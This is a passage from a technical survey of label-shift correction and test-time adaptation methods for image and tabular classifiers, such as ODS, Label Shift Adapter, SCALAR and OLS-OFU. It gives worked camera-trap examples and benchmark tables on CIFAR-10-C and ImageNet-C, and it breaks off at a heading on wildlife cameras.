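Both estimators in the second step assume that p(x|y) stays fixed, which is false in this benchmark. On images and tables, their label frequency estimates were still often more accurate with an adapted classifier than with the plain one. Better features probably help by separating the classes more clearly and by making each class look more similar across the two locations.

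The slides also contain a theorem on the confusion-matrix estimate, which puts a ceiling on the bias worked out earlier for the puma camera. Let w be the true ratios of new to old class frequencies and ŵ the estimated ones. With k classes and unlimited data,

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ k × ‖w‖ × κ × TV

Here TV is the largest change in the distribution of the classifier's outputs within a class. The condition number κ is the ratio of the confusion matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, and it is high when the classifier confuses the classes.

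At the camera with flag rates of 70% and 30%, the true ratios are 0.2 for pumas and 1.8 for deer, κ is 1.25 and TV is 0.2. The bound on the error is 2 × 1.81 × 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.91. The estimated ratios are 0.6 and 1.4, an error of 0.57. The theorem therefore supports re-weighting when the conditional shift is small and the classifier is good. It is much less reassuring with 100 classes, because k multiplies the bound. Computing TV also requires labels from the new location.

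### From one batch to a stream

Some of these findings should carry over to streams. A method that relies on balanced classes will have the same problem when inputs arrive gradually, and it will probably be worse, because a small batch is often less balanced than the whole location. Re-weighting also works on one input at a time.

Pseudo-balancing is harder to apply online. Garg and colleagues' methods pass over the new data many times, whereas a deployed model must often make predictions before it has received examples of most classes. If a camera has photographed only deer so far, resampling cannot add pumas to the data. The benchmark also keeps the new label frequencies constant, so it does not show how quickly a method adapts to a change or whether its errors build up over thousands of updates.

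### Later tests with pretrained models

The networks in RLSbench, such as ResNet-50 and the language model DistilBERT, are small by current standards. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), a survey, reports that CLIP with a ResNet-50 averages 71.8% on the standard version of Office-Home without any training on the dataset. The best adaptation method in that comparison uses a transformer version of CLIP and reaches 88.4%. Weighted DANN reached 62.3% in the experiments by Tachet des Combes and colleagues described earlier. But Garg and colleagues criticised this kind of benchmark for its lack of label shift, so the higher scores are not evidence that newer methods tolerate changed label frequencies.

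Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, tested that directly with CLIP on eleven image datasets. They varied how many of the possible classes appeared in a batch. Three existing methods make different assumptions about this. ZLaP spreads labels between similar images, TransCLIP fits one cluster of features to each class, and EM-Dirichlet penalises predictions that use many classes. The table gives average accuracy in percent, compared with 65.2% for CLIP without adaptation:

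| Batch size | Classes present | ZLaP | TransCLIP | EM-Dirichlet | StatA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1–4 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| 64 | 5–25 | 44.7 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| 1,000 | 5–25 | 41.5 | 56.5 | 64.4 | 69.7 |
| 1,000 | 50–100 | 58.4 | 64.4 | 33.6 | 69.0 |
| Whole dataset | All | 66.4 | 70.3 | 29.5 | 69.9 |

TransCLIP was the best method when all classes were present but lost 26 points when only a few were. EM-Dirichlet had the opposite problem. The weakness that Garg and colleagues found therefore persisted with a much stronger model. An adaptation method that makes the wrong assumption about class frequencies can still do far worse than no adaptation.

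StatA, the team's own method, limits how far a few images can move a class. CLIP represents each class name as a point in the same space as the images. StatA places the centre of a class at

β × (average of the images assigned to it) + (1 − β) × (point for the class name), with β = n/(n + 1)

where n is the number of images assigned to the class. A class with no images stays at the point for its name, and a class with nine images moves nine tenths of the way to their average. The team used the same formula in every test. StatA still fell below unadapted CLIP in some cases, for example on satellite images in batches of 64 with 5 to 25 classes allowed (45.0% against 48.3%). The experiments also did not vary conditional shift separately, as RLSbench does by combining several datasets with several label distributions.

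Foundation models for tables show a similar weakness. One such model, TabPFN, takes labelled examples as part of its input and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. *Mitigating Label Shift in Tabular In-Context Learning via Test-Time Posterior Adjustment* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that TabPFN often favours the most common class in those examples. The paper's correction, DistPFN, rescales the output probabilities to reduce the influence of class frequencies in the examples, without changing the model. This is close to the re-weighting that worked well on tables in RLSbench.

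Zanella and colleagues also ran CLIP on streams in batches of 128. When the classes arrived one after another, Tent averaged 64.5%, slightly below unadapted CLIP, because its accuracy on the satellite images fell from 48.3% to 37.0%. StatA averaged 69.1%, compared with 67.0% on the least correlated of the streams, where each batch contained a wider mix of classes. Correlation between successive inputs can therefore help a method that adjusts to the classes present, but it harms methods that assume a balanced mix.

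## Test-time adaptation with a running estimate of label frequencies

On a stream with joint shift, a method must update the network and track the label frequencies at the same time. When a few classes dominate a batch, standard test-time adaptation can perform worse than not adapting the network at all.

### Why skewed classes break the usual updates

Suppose one channel of a network separates deer from pumas. In the training photographs, half the deer give a value of −1.5 and half −0.5, while half the pumas give 0.5 and half 1.5. The mean is 0, and the network predicts "puma" when the value minus the mean is positive. A new camera takes brighter pictures, which raises every value by 2.

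| Batch at the new camera | Batch mean | Accuracy using the old mean | Accuracy using the batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deer, 10 pumas | 2.0 | 50% | 100% |
| 16 deer, 4 pumas | 1.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 20 deer | 1.0 | 0% | 50% |

With the old mean, the network calls every animal a puma. Subtracting the batch mean fixes this if the batch is balanced. In the second batch, the many deer pull the mean down to 1.4, so the network mistakes the deer with a value of 1.5 for pumas, and all its errors are on the common species. If the pictures had not become brighter, the network would have classified every animal correctly with the old mean, and the batch mean would still have given 60% and 50%.

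The same error occurs in real networks. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) computed the batch statistics from images of a single class, and the network then did very poorly on that class. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) found that accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, fell below 50% when the new data contained only one class. Keeping the old statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers prevented most of the loss in accuracy, but keeping them in the first layers did not. Late layers probably respond more to what an object is, so their averages depend more on the mix of classes.

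Entropy minimisation fails differently. With two classes, let z be the log-odds of puma and p the corresponding probability. The gradient of the entropy is −z p(1 − p), so a step with learning rate η changes z by

η z p(1 − p)

Each photograph therefore pushes the network towards the class the network already predicts for it. Suppose the update can change only an offset that all photographs share. A photograph with a 0.7 probability of puma pushes this offset by 0.18η towards puma, and one with a 0.7 probability of deer pushes it equally far towards deer. These pushes cancel in a balanced batch, but if 16 photographs lean towards deer and 4 towards puma, the average push is 0.11η towards deer.

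The offset should move somewhat in that direction if deer are more common. Re-weighting from equal frequencies to 80% deer would move it by ln 4 = 1.39 and stop there. Entropy minimisation has no such stopping point, and in this example it continues until the network labels every animal a deer.

### ODS: estimating frequencies from similar images

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *ODS*, designed a method for streams where both the inputs and the label frequencies change. It can be added to Tent and other test-time methods. They assume generalized label shift, meaning that some representation keeps each class stable, and they start from a bound on how much the error can change:

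|old error − new error| ≤ C × Σ |1 − q(y)/w(y)| × (highest old class error) + 2(k − 1) × (largest change in any confusion rate)

Here q contains the true label frequencies, w contains the estimated ones, k is the number of classes, and C is a constant. The first term of the earlier bound by Tachet des Combes and colleagues grew with the label shift. In the new bound, the first term depends on how well the method estimates the frequencies, and the second depends on how stable the features are. At the camera with 10% pumas and flag rates of 70% and 30%, the sum in the first term is 1.6 if the method assumes equal frequencies and 0.95 if it estimates 30% pumas. The second term is 0.4 in both cases.

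The inequality is a useful motivation but does not hold exactly. Suppose that the flag rates stay at 90% and 10%, pumas make up 5% of the animals, and the method estimates that share correctly. Both terms are then zero, so the inequality implies that the error stays at 10%. But only 32% of flagged animals are pumas, so correct re-weighting labels every animal a deer, which gives an error of 5%.

ODS estimates the frequencies in four steps:

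1. The original network assigns class probabilities to each image in a batch of 64.
2. The adapted network's features show which images in the batch are similar.
3. Each image's probabilities move towards those of similar images.
4. A queue stores the most likely class of each recent image, and the shares in the queue are the estimate w. The queue holds 20 images per class, or 200 for CIFAR-10.

The third step repeats the update

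z_i(y) ∝ f_0(y|x_i) × exp(Σ_j s_ij z_j(y))

where f_0 is the original network, s_ij the similarity of images i and j, and z_i the smoothed probabilities for image i. Suppose the original network gives a photograph a 0.6 probability of puma, and two neighbours with similarity 0.8 each have a 0.9 probability of deer. After one update, the photograph has a 0.71 probability of deer.

ODS uses the estimate w to weight the entropy loss when it updates the network. Each class gets a weight proportional to 1 − w(y), so common classes count for less. If one of ten classes makes up 53% of the images and the rest are equally common, that class gets about half the weight of each of the others.

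ODS computes its final prediction by taking the square root of the product of z_i(y) and the adapted network's probability, then normalising. In the example, if the adapted network gives the photograph a 0.55 probability of puma, the final prediction is deer with probability 0.58. The formula uses the image's own smoothed probabilities rather than w. Zhou and colleagues also tried re-weighting with w directly, but considered it too sensitive to errors in the estimate.

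### What ODS gains, and from which part

Zhou and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, one after another. During each, they made one class 2, 5 or 10 times as common as each of the others. At a factor of 10, it filled 53% of the stream. They compared ODS with methods including CoTTA, which learns from the predictions of a slowly changing copy of the network, and NOTE, which limits how far the normalisation departs from the training statistics and updates on a memory balanced by predicted class. These are accuracies in percent:

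| Method | Balanced | Factor 2 | Factor 5 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5 | 56.4 | 56.1 | 55.8 |
| New batch statistics | 79.0 | 78.3 | 71.8 | 60.7 |
| Tent | 53.0 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 56.2 |
| CoTTA | 82.3 | 81.8 | 73.6 | 60.6 |
| NOTE | 80.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| ODS added to NOTE | 81.9 | 81.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |

New batch statistics and CoTTA lost most of their benefit as the skew grew. Tent did poorly on the balanced stream because it had more time to collapse there. Each corruption had 10,000 images in that stream, compared with 1,900 at a skew factor of 10.

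The damage depends on how concentrated the skew is. On CIFAR-100-C, the team made ten related classes more common. At a factor of 10, these classes made up 53% of the stream. Accuracy with new batch statistics stayed at about 53% throughout. NOTE's accuracy fell to 47.1%, and adding ODS raised it to 55.8%.

Most of the gain comes from the prediction step. At a factor of 10 on CIFAR-10-C, using the estimated frequencies only to weight the updates raised Tent from 56.2% to 59.0% and left CoTTA and NOTE almost unchanged. Adding the prediction step brought Tent to 66.0%, CoTTA to 74.7% and NOTE to 80.7%. With NOTE, direct re-weighting by w reached 79.5%.

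Some of this gain does not depend on label shift, because combining two networks and smoothing across similar images helps even when every class is equally common. On balanced streams, ODS improved NOTE by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10-C and 5.2 points on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 3.5 and 8.8 points at a factor of 10.

Conditional shift makes the original network's average prediction a poor estimate of the label frequencies, so ODS smooths the predictions before averaging them. Zhou and colleagues measured the estimates' error using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The average divergence was 0.066 for ODS, compared with 0.135 when the same queue held NOTE's predictions. Assuming equal frequencies would give around 0.5.

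However, smoothing can also magnify a bias. For example, a camera might photograph only deer, against a background that makes the original network give each one a 0.6 probability of being a puma. If each photograph has three neighbours with similarity 0.8, the neighbours reinforce the shared error, and repeated updates raise the probability to 0.92. The queue then contains only puma labels, so the estimated frequency of pumas is 100%, whereas a plain average of the original probabilities would be 60%. Noise and blur on CIFAR images do not test this case because they do not introduce a misleading background.

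### Label Shift Adapter: from frequencies to parameters

ODS assumes that the training classes were balanced. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2023) considers networks trained on unbalanced data. Such networks tend to favour the classes that were common in training, and entropy minimisation makes these predictions more confident even when those classes are rare in the test data.

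Their adapter is a small module that takes the estimated label frequencies and changes the last part of the network accordingly. If h is the vector of features that enters the final layer, and W and b are that layer's weights and offsets, the new class scores are

(γh + β)(W + ΔW) + (b + Δb)

The adapter takes a single number as input and outputs γ, β, ΔW and Δb. Each class has a score, from −1 for the rarest class in training to +1 for the most common, and the input is the average score over the stream. With two classes and 80% deer in training, the input is 0.6 if the stream has the same label frequencies as training, 0 if the classes are equally frequent and −0.6 if the training frequencies are reversed.

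Park and colleagues train the adapter before deployment, on the labelled training data and with the rest of the network frozen. At each step, they feed it the training frequencies, equal frequencies or the training frequencies in reverse order. They then add τ log p_old(y) to the class scores when computing the loss, with τ = 0, 1 or 2 respectively. The scores that minimise this loss satisfy

exp(score for y) ∝ p_old(y)^(1−τ) × p_old(x|y)

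With 80% deer in training, τ = 0 therefore produces a classifier suited to 80% deer, τ = 1 one suited to 50%, and τ = 2 one suited to 20%. The adapter learns to produce all three and to interpolate between them. This training includes no changes in p(x|y), so the test-time method combined with the adapter must handle the conditional shift.

In deployment, the running estimate starts from equal frequencies for all labels. After each batch of 64 images, the new estimate is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the average prediction for the batch. After ten batches, the starting value still has a weight of 35%. The adapter sets its parameters from this estimate, and entropy minimisation tunes the normalisation layers using the corrected predictions. Those predictions also feed the next estimate, so an error in the estimate can sustain itself.

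### Results with unbalanced training data

For CIFAR-10-C, the team trained a ResNet-18 on data where the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. They had already used a loss that compensates for this imbalance. The test streams had the classes in the training order of frequency, equally common, or in reverse order. IABN is the normalisation layer from NOTE. The table gives accuracy in percent:

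| Method | Training order, 50:1 | Balanced | Reverse order, 50:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.8 | 44.7 | 33.9 |
| New batch statistics | 78.6 | 53.2 | 25.2 |
| Tent | 80.4 | 43.7 | 20.3 |
| Tent with adapter | 80.4 | 53.9 | 30.3 |
| IABN | 76.2 | 62.2 | 49.7 |
| IABN with direct re-weighting | 78.9 | 58.9 | 39.7 |
| IABN with adapter | 80.6 | 63.3 | 71.6 |
| IABN with adapter, true frequencies | 81.6 | 69.6 | 72.9 |

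The adapter improved Tent by ten points on the reversed stream, but Tent still did worse than no adaptation. Both the normalisation and the frequency correction have to handle the skew, and the adapter did well only when combined with IABN.

Direct re-weighting by the estimated frequencies made IABN worse on the balanced and reversed streams, although the re-weighted version also included entropy minimisation. A likely reason is that the network's predictions still favoured the classes that were common in training, so the estimate did too, and re-weighting strengthened the bias.

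The last two rows show how much errors in the frequency estimate reduce accuracy. On the balanced stream, supplying the true frequencies raised accuracy by 6.2 points. The classes there were equally common, so the error in the estimate came from the network misclassifying corrupted images, plus some sampling noise. Averaged over seven streams, supplying the true frequencies raised accuracy by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10-C, 1.0 on CIFAR-100-C and 0.2 on ImageNet-C.

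An ablation on CIFAR-100-C suggests that the adapter mainly learns a better form of re-weighting. A version that changed only the class offsets, Δb, averaged 37.9% accuracy, compared with 38.0% for the full adapter and 32.2% for direct re-weighting. Changing Δb adds a fixed amount to each class score, as re-weighting does, but the adapter derives all these amounts from one number instead of 100 noisy frequencies. Under the largest shift, the full adapter was more accurate than the offset-only version, at 25.5% against 24.1%.

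The single number also limits which label distributions the adapter can tell apart. If a stream contains only one class, and that class had a middling frequency in training, the input is near zero and the adapter responds as if the classes were balanced. The three kinds of test stream all match situations the adapter was trained on.

This helps explain a large gap between benchmarks. One version of VisDA-C, which trains on computer-generated objects and tests on photographs, reversed the ranking of classes by frequency between training and test data. Tent scored 48.7% on it, below the unadapted network's 51.5%, and the adapter raised Tent's score to 73.0%. On DomainNet, whose photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art differ naturally in label frequencies, the adapter raised Tent's average from 70.3% to 71.6% but lowered accuracy in two of the twelve pairs of training and test domains.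 The DomainNet result is probably a better guide to the gain at a new location, where label frequencies seldom reverse so neatly.

### Methods from 2026

Recent work focuses more on preventing collapse. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents SCALAR, an add-on for methods that train a network on its own predictions. SCALAR keeps a queue of recent predictions and rescales them until each class has a chosen total probability, by default the same for every class. The rescaled predictions then serve as training targets.

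A network that gives four photographs deer probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 assigns a total of 3.2 to deer and 0.8 to puma. Multiplying the deer probabilities by 0.625 and the puma probabilities by 2.5 makes each total 2. Normalising each photograph's probabilities then gives deer targets of 0.69, 0.69, 0.50 and 0.27. If all four animals are deer, the last target wrongly favours puma, but the network no longer drifts towards predicting only deer.

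Amar and Lindenbaum tested a vision transformer on ImageNet-C streams where 50 of the 1,000 classes supplied 84% of the images and these 50 changed with each corruption. The table gives the average error in percent over three runs, depending on how quickly the network adapts:

| Adaptation speed | Without SCALAR | Equal class totals | True class totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.8 | 48.1 | 46.1 |
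| Medium | 48.3 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Low | 47.5 | 49.1 | 48.2 |

Without SCALAR, the network collapsed in two of three runs at high speed but was stable at low speed, where forcing equal totals made it slightly worse. Knowing the true frequencies reduced the error by only 0.4 to 2.0 points compared with assuming equal ones, so in this test stability mattered much more than an accurate estimate. On balanced streams, SCALAR lowered the error from 38.1% to 36.1%. The best earlier method that Amar and Lindenbaum list had an error of 39.2%, though its settings may have differed.

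*BP-TTA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) balances the images instead of the predictions. It drops surplus images of common classes from each batch and adds earlier images of rarer classes that the model classified confidently. It also keeps a typical feature vector for each class and updates it as conditions change. Because it sorts images by predicted class, wrong predictions undermine it in the same way they undermine pseudo-balancing.

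The same running average of predictions can lead to opposite corrections. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) lowers the scores of classes that the model has predicted often, because it attributes the excess to a bias in CLIP rather than to the data. Direct re-weighting raises those scores. If one of ten classes receives 30% of the predictions, re-weighting from equal frequencies multiplies its probability by 3, while the CLIP correction divides it by 3. The right correction depends on whether the class is really common, which can't be determined from the average prediction alone.

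### Checking for over-correction

A method for joint shift should do no harm when only one shift, or neither, is present, and this needs checking. In *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), dividing the predictions of a model trained on unbalanced data by the training label frequencies helped on a roughly balanced stream. On a stream that kept the training imbalance, the same correction suppressed classes that were still common, and so gave lower accuracy than assuming nothing about the frequencies.

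In *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) ran two such controls on TALOR, their method for streams that may also contain objects of unknown classes. TALOR finds the feature directions that most affect the final layer's class scores, estimates how far the new images have drifted along them, and subtracts the drift without updating the network. Part of this estimate is the average feature of recent images, which also reflects the mix of classes, so TALOR could over-correct in the same way as batch normalisation.

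On ImageNet-C without unknown classes, TALOR raised the accuracy of an unadapted vision transformer from 49.8% to 55.9%. The controls used 5,000 clean images each. With balanced classes, accuracy rose by 0.12 points. Under label shift alone, it fell by 0.06, 0.16 and 0.46 points when the most common class was 1, 10 and 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Six other test-time methods changed accuracy by between −0.50 and +0.26 points.

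These losses are small compared with the gain on corrupted images, but the label shift was mild. With 1,000 classes and a ratio of 100 to 1, the most common class makes up about one image in 215, so a typical batch of 64 contains none. In the most skewed ODS streams, one class made up about 34 of every 64 images, and when a herd is in front of a camera trap, all 64 could show the same species. The controls therefore do not show that TALOR is safe on such heavily skewed streams.

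They also show that none of the methods gained much from the changed frequencies, as re-weighting can.

### Adapting under a time limit

Most comparisons let each method finish before the next batch arrives. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) instead tested nine test-time methods under time limits. They ran a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, covering all 240 combinations of 16 time limits and 15 corruptions. The table covers five of the methods. ETA updates only on selected images, SHOT-IM rewards confident but varied predictions, and CMF filters the changes to the network's parameters.

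In the "deadline" column, batches arrive as fast as the unadapted network can process them, and any batch the method misses counts as wrong. In the "delay" column, a prediction loses half its value if the user waits 50 milliseconds for it. In the "budget" column, the method may use one extra second in total over 781 batches, and the network stays fixed once that second is used up. All scores are percentages.

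| Method | Time per batch (ms) | No limit | Deadline | Delay | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 39 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| New batch statistics | 41 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Tent | 97 | 42.9 | 16.6 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| ETA | 98 | 48.4 | 18.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| SHOT-IM | 121 | 42.4 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 32.2 |
| CMF | 160 | 49.1 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |

Without a time limit, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruptions, but it came first in only 29 of the 240 timed combinations, compared with 103 for ETA. Under the strict deadline, ETA processed 41% of the batches, so its accuracy of 45.6% on those batches fell to 18.7% overall. The usual ranking returned when batches arrived a quarter as often.

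The budget results show that stopping adaptation early can be harmful. Tent, ETA and CMF used up their extra second within about 20 batches, and the networks, which were no longer being updated, then fell to 0.1% accuracy, the level of random guessing. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to normalisation statistics that had not yet settled. SHOT-IM kept the statistics from training and avoided the collapse.

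Under tight limits, recomputing batch statistics was one of the best choices, but it is also among the methods that skewed classes harm most easily. The *Tempora* streams mixed the classes at random, so its rankings may not apply to a camera that records only one species for an hour. LAME, which was designed for correlated streams and smooths predictions between similar images, did worse than no adaptation in all 240 combinations.

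ODS and Label Shift Adapter were not among the methods tested, but their own papers report little extra computation. ODS added 12% to NOTE's running time, and the adapter added about 0.02% to the arithmetic in one pass through a ResNet-18.

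## Updating the network's features during deployment

The online label-shift algorithms described earlier re-weight a fixed network or train only its last layer. In *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, Wu, Datta and colleagues also updated the earlier layers, which compute the features that the last layer turns into class scores. Their example is a classifier that detects concussions in MRI scans. Concussions are more common in the skiing season, and re-weighting can correct for that. But another clinic's scanner may produce images with a different brightness and resolution, and correcting for that requires different features.

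### The loop, step by step

Before deployment, the developer trains the network on labelled data with two losses, the usual one and a self-supervised one. Wu, Datta and colleagues tried three self-supervised losses: predicting how far an image has been rotated, entropy minimisation, and MoCo. The first two appeared in earlier sections. MoCo trains the network to give two altered versions of the same image similar features and different images dissimilar ones.

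In deployment, a small batch of unlabelled images arrives at each step. The method, OLS-OFU, then works as follows:

1. Run the label-shift algorithm on the new images to update its estimate of the label frequencies. This uses the latest network and that network's own confusion matrix on held-out labelled data.
2. Once τ batches have accumulated, take a gradient step on the self-supervised loss for all of their images. This changes only the feature layers.
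3. Retrain the last layer from random starting values on stored training data, with the features frozen.
4. Recalibrate the network by temperature scaling on the held-out data.
5. Re-weight the outputs with the latest frequency estimate, and use the result for the next batch.

Only the first and last of these steps run between feature updates. ATLAS and gradient descent on the parameters both train the last layer themselves, so they predict without the retrained layer or the re-weighting.

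### Why the label-shift step comes first

The gradient-based algorithms estimate the loss by multiplying each class's estimated frequency by the network's loss on labelled examples of that class. This estimate is unbiased if the two factors are independent. The frequency estimate depends on the new images, so the network must not have learned from them yet. Wu, Datta and colleagues prove that if it has, the gradient estimate is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

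The puma classifier from earlier sections can illustrate the problem. Suppose half the animals are pumas, and the classifier flags 90% of pumas and 10% of deer. One flagged photograph gives an estimated puma share of 112.5% and one unflagged photograph gives −12.5%, which correctly average 50%. Now suppose the features have already been updated on the same photograph, and the updated network misclassifies 8% of pumas if the photograph was flagged and 12% if it was not. Pumas then contribute 0.5 × 10% = 5 percentage points to the error rate on average, but the average estimate is

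0.5 × 1.125 × 8% + 0.5 × (−0.125) × 12% = 3.75%

The estimate is too low because the high frequency estimates always coincide with the low error rate.

### Why the last layer needs retraining

Re-weighting works only if the network's outputs are close to the true class probabilities at the training locations, and a feature update can make them inaccurate. Suppose a feature is 0 for deer and 2 for pumas, and the last layer puts the boundary at 1. If the update moves the two values to 2 and 4, the last layer will classify every deer as a puma. Retraining the last layer on the stored photographs moves the boundary to 3, and re-weighting works again.

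A boundary of 3 is right at a new location only if deer and pumas there also have values near 2 and 4. This is the generalized label shift assumption, with the updated features as the representation h(x).

### The two terms of the loss bound

With FLH-FTL, the frequency tracker from *Online Label Shift*, the guarantee has the form

average loss ≤ (average loss of the updated networks, re-weighted with the true frequencies) + (tracking error)

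For a fixed number of classes, and up to logarithmic factors, the tracking error is of the order of

(V/T)^(1/3) / σ^(2/3) + 1/(σ√T)

where V is the total drift in the label frequencies over T steps. The other quantity, σ, is the smallest singular value of any confusion matrix that the updated networks have during the stream.

The first term of the bound measures the quality of the features. If the features never change, the bound reduces to the one for FLH-FTL alone. The bound improves only if the updated networks do better than the original when both use the true label frequencies. The theorem does not prove that self-supervision achieves this, so Wu, Datta and colleagues tested it in experiments and found an improvement on clean images and on three kinds of corrupted images, under two patterns of label shift.

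Updating the features can increase the tracking error. A single update that makes two classes hard to tell apart lowers σ and weakens the bound for the whole stream. For ATLAS and gradient descent on the parameters, the measure of drift also includes the changes in loss that feature updates cause. Wu, Datta and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the measure much larger, which might slow convergence.

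The version that uses gradient descent on the re-weighting still needs the loss to be convex, and this must now hold for every updated network. *Label Shift Meets Online Learning* (2025) criticises existing online methods for violating this assumption and for estimating the label frequencies inconsistently. All the guarantees assume that p(x|y) stays fixed, so they cover only pure label shift.

### Results under pure label shift

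The main experiment used CIFAR-10 streams of 1,000 steps, with ten images per step. The label frequencies moved between a single class and an equal mix of all ten, completing a cycle about every 32 steps. This makes V about 110, so (V/T)^(1/3) is about 0.48 before multiplying by any constants. The actual error rates were far lower, so the bound is useful for showing how the error scales but not for predicting its value.

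The table gives the error in percent when rotation is the self-supervised task:

| Label-shift algorithm | No feature updates | Every step | Every 10 steps | Every 50 | Every 100 | Every 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 11.9 | 11.3 | 9.93 | 8.15 | 7.33 | 11.6 |
| Follow The History | 12.04 | 11.2 | 10.2 | 8.89 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| Gradient descent on the re-weighting | 13.65 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 13.5 |
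| Gradient descent on the parameters | 11.54 | 11.4 | 10.5 | 9.27 | 8.35 | 11.3 |
| ATLAS | 12.18 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 12.1 |
| FLH-FTL | 12.02 | 11.2 | 9.93 | 8.27 | 7.45 | 11.7 |

Updating every 100 steps reduced FLH-FTL's mistakes by 38% and increased its running time from 1.15 to 4.15 minutes. Updating at every step took 285 minutes, or about 17 seconds per step, and helped much less.

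A gradient computed from ten images is noisy, and at some points in the cycle nearly all ten belong to one class. A batch of 1,000 images covers about three full cycles. Waiting 500 steps between updates is too long for this stream, because the second of the two updates comes after the last prediction.

Wu, Datta and colleagues recommend starting with τ = 100 because of these test errors, so 7.45% is the lowest error across five settings, selected using test labels. The result is unlikely to be luck, since the same setting was best for all six algorithms and all three self-supervised losses. But the best interval could easily differ on a longer stream or with larger batches, and they tested no intervals between 100 and 500.

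The choice of self-supervised loss matters at least as much. These are the errors for FLH-FTL:

| Self-supervised loss | No feature updates | Every step | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 12.02 | 11.2 | 7.45 |
| Entropy minimisation | 11.63 | 10.6 | 7.04 |
| MoCo | 6.45 | 8.55 | 5.15 |

The MoCo network did better without feature updates than the other two networks did with them, probably because it had already trained with MoCo before deployment. A developer may therefore gain more from better training beforehand than from updating the features later.

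Updating the features at every step with MoCo raised the error for five of the six algorithms, although the paper states that feature updates helped at every interval. MoCo pushes apart the features of different images in a batch, which is counterproductive when most of the images show the same kind of object.

The team also tested updating the features before running the label-shift algorithm. With updates at every step, this order raised the error of all six algorithms by 0.45 to 1.03 points. With updates every 100 steps, FLH-FTL's error rose from 7.53% to 8.29%, and the other five also did worse. The second comparison is weak evidence because it counts only the steps with a feature update. Each stream has ten such steps, containing 100 images in total, so the difference for FLH-FTL is less than one image per stream.

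FLH-FTL does not use the gradient estimate, so biased gradients cannot explain why the order matters for it. A network that has just learned from ten images probably makes different mistakes on them than on the held-out data. Its confusion matrix would then give the wrong correction for those images.

Retraining the last layer requires stored training data, which a small device may not have room for. With FLH-FTL, the error depended on how much of a 10,000-image training set was available:

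| Training data stored | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.45 |
| 60% | 8.04 |
| 20% | 9.51 |
| 5% | 10.34 |
| None, original last layer kept | 10.43 |
| No feature updates | 12.02 |

About a third of the gain remains when no training data is stored, but the method still needs the held-out labelled images for the confusion matrix and the calibration.

In another experiment, the team trained the features on predicted labels as well as on the self-supervised loss, using only images on which five networks agreed. With ten images per step, this gave no improvement, perhaps because the networks agreed on too few images. It helped when the team drew 50 images per step and used at most ten on which the networks agreed. Training on true labels gave the lowest error.

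Feature updates also improved all six algorithms on STL10 and CINIC-10, two other sets of everyday photographs, and on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. The paper reports no error bars, which makes small differences between algorithms unreliable.

### Results when the images change too

To test joint shift, Wu, Datta and colleagues kept the clean CIFAR-10 training data and drew the streams from CIFAR-10-C, with mild noise, fog or pixelation. Feature updates again lowered the error of all six label-shift algorithms, for every corruption and both patterns of label shift. They present these results as bar charts without printed values.

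But Wu, Datta and colleagues report in the appendix that the combined method "cannot outperform" feature updates alone. In the 2023 workshop version, some label-shift algorithms alone did worse than feature updates alone on corrupted images, but better on clean ones.

This result is disappointing for the frequency correction. The label frequencies varied just as widely in the corrupted streams, and at some steps almost every image belonged to one class, so accurate re-weighting should have helped a great deal. The frequency estimates or the calibration were probably still poor after the feature updates, since both rely on clean held-out images.

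Better features should at least reduce the bias. When 10% of the animals at the puma camera were pumas, and the classifier flagged 70% of pumas and 30% of other animals there, the estimated puma share was 30%. Suppose that feature updates change those rates to 85% and 15%, while the rates on the held-out photographs stay at 90% and 10%. The classifier then flags 22% of the animals at the camera, and the estimate falls to (0.22 − 0.1)/0.8 = 15%.

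Whether self-supervision moves the flag rates in this direction is an empirical question. Wu, Datta and colleagues argue that it brings old and new features closer together, and that perfectly aligned features would satisfy generalized label shift. The second claim holds if the features match within each class, but matching only the overall distributions is not enough, as the calculation for DANN showed.

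The corrupted streams are also a fairly easy kind of joint shift. Each has a single mild corruption throughout, so only the label frequencies vary over time and the features adapt to a fixed target. Noise and fog also affect every class in much the same way, unlike a misleading background at a new camera. Wu, Datta and colleagues leave two harder cases to future work: corruptions that change during the stream, and larger changes such as from cartoons to realistic images.

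### A later test on wildlife cameras

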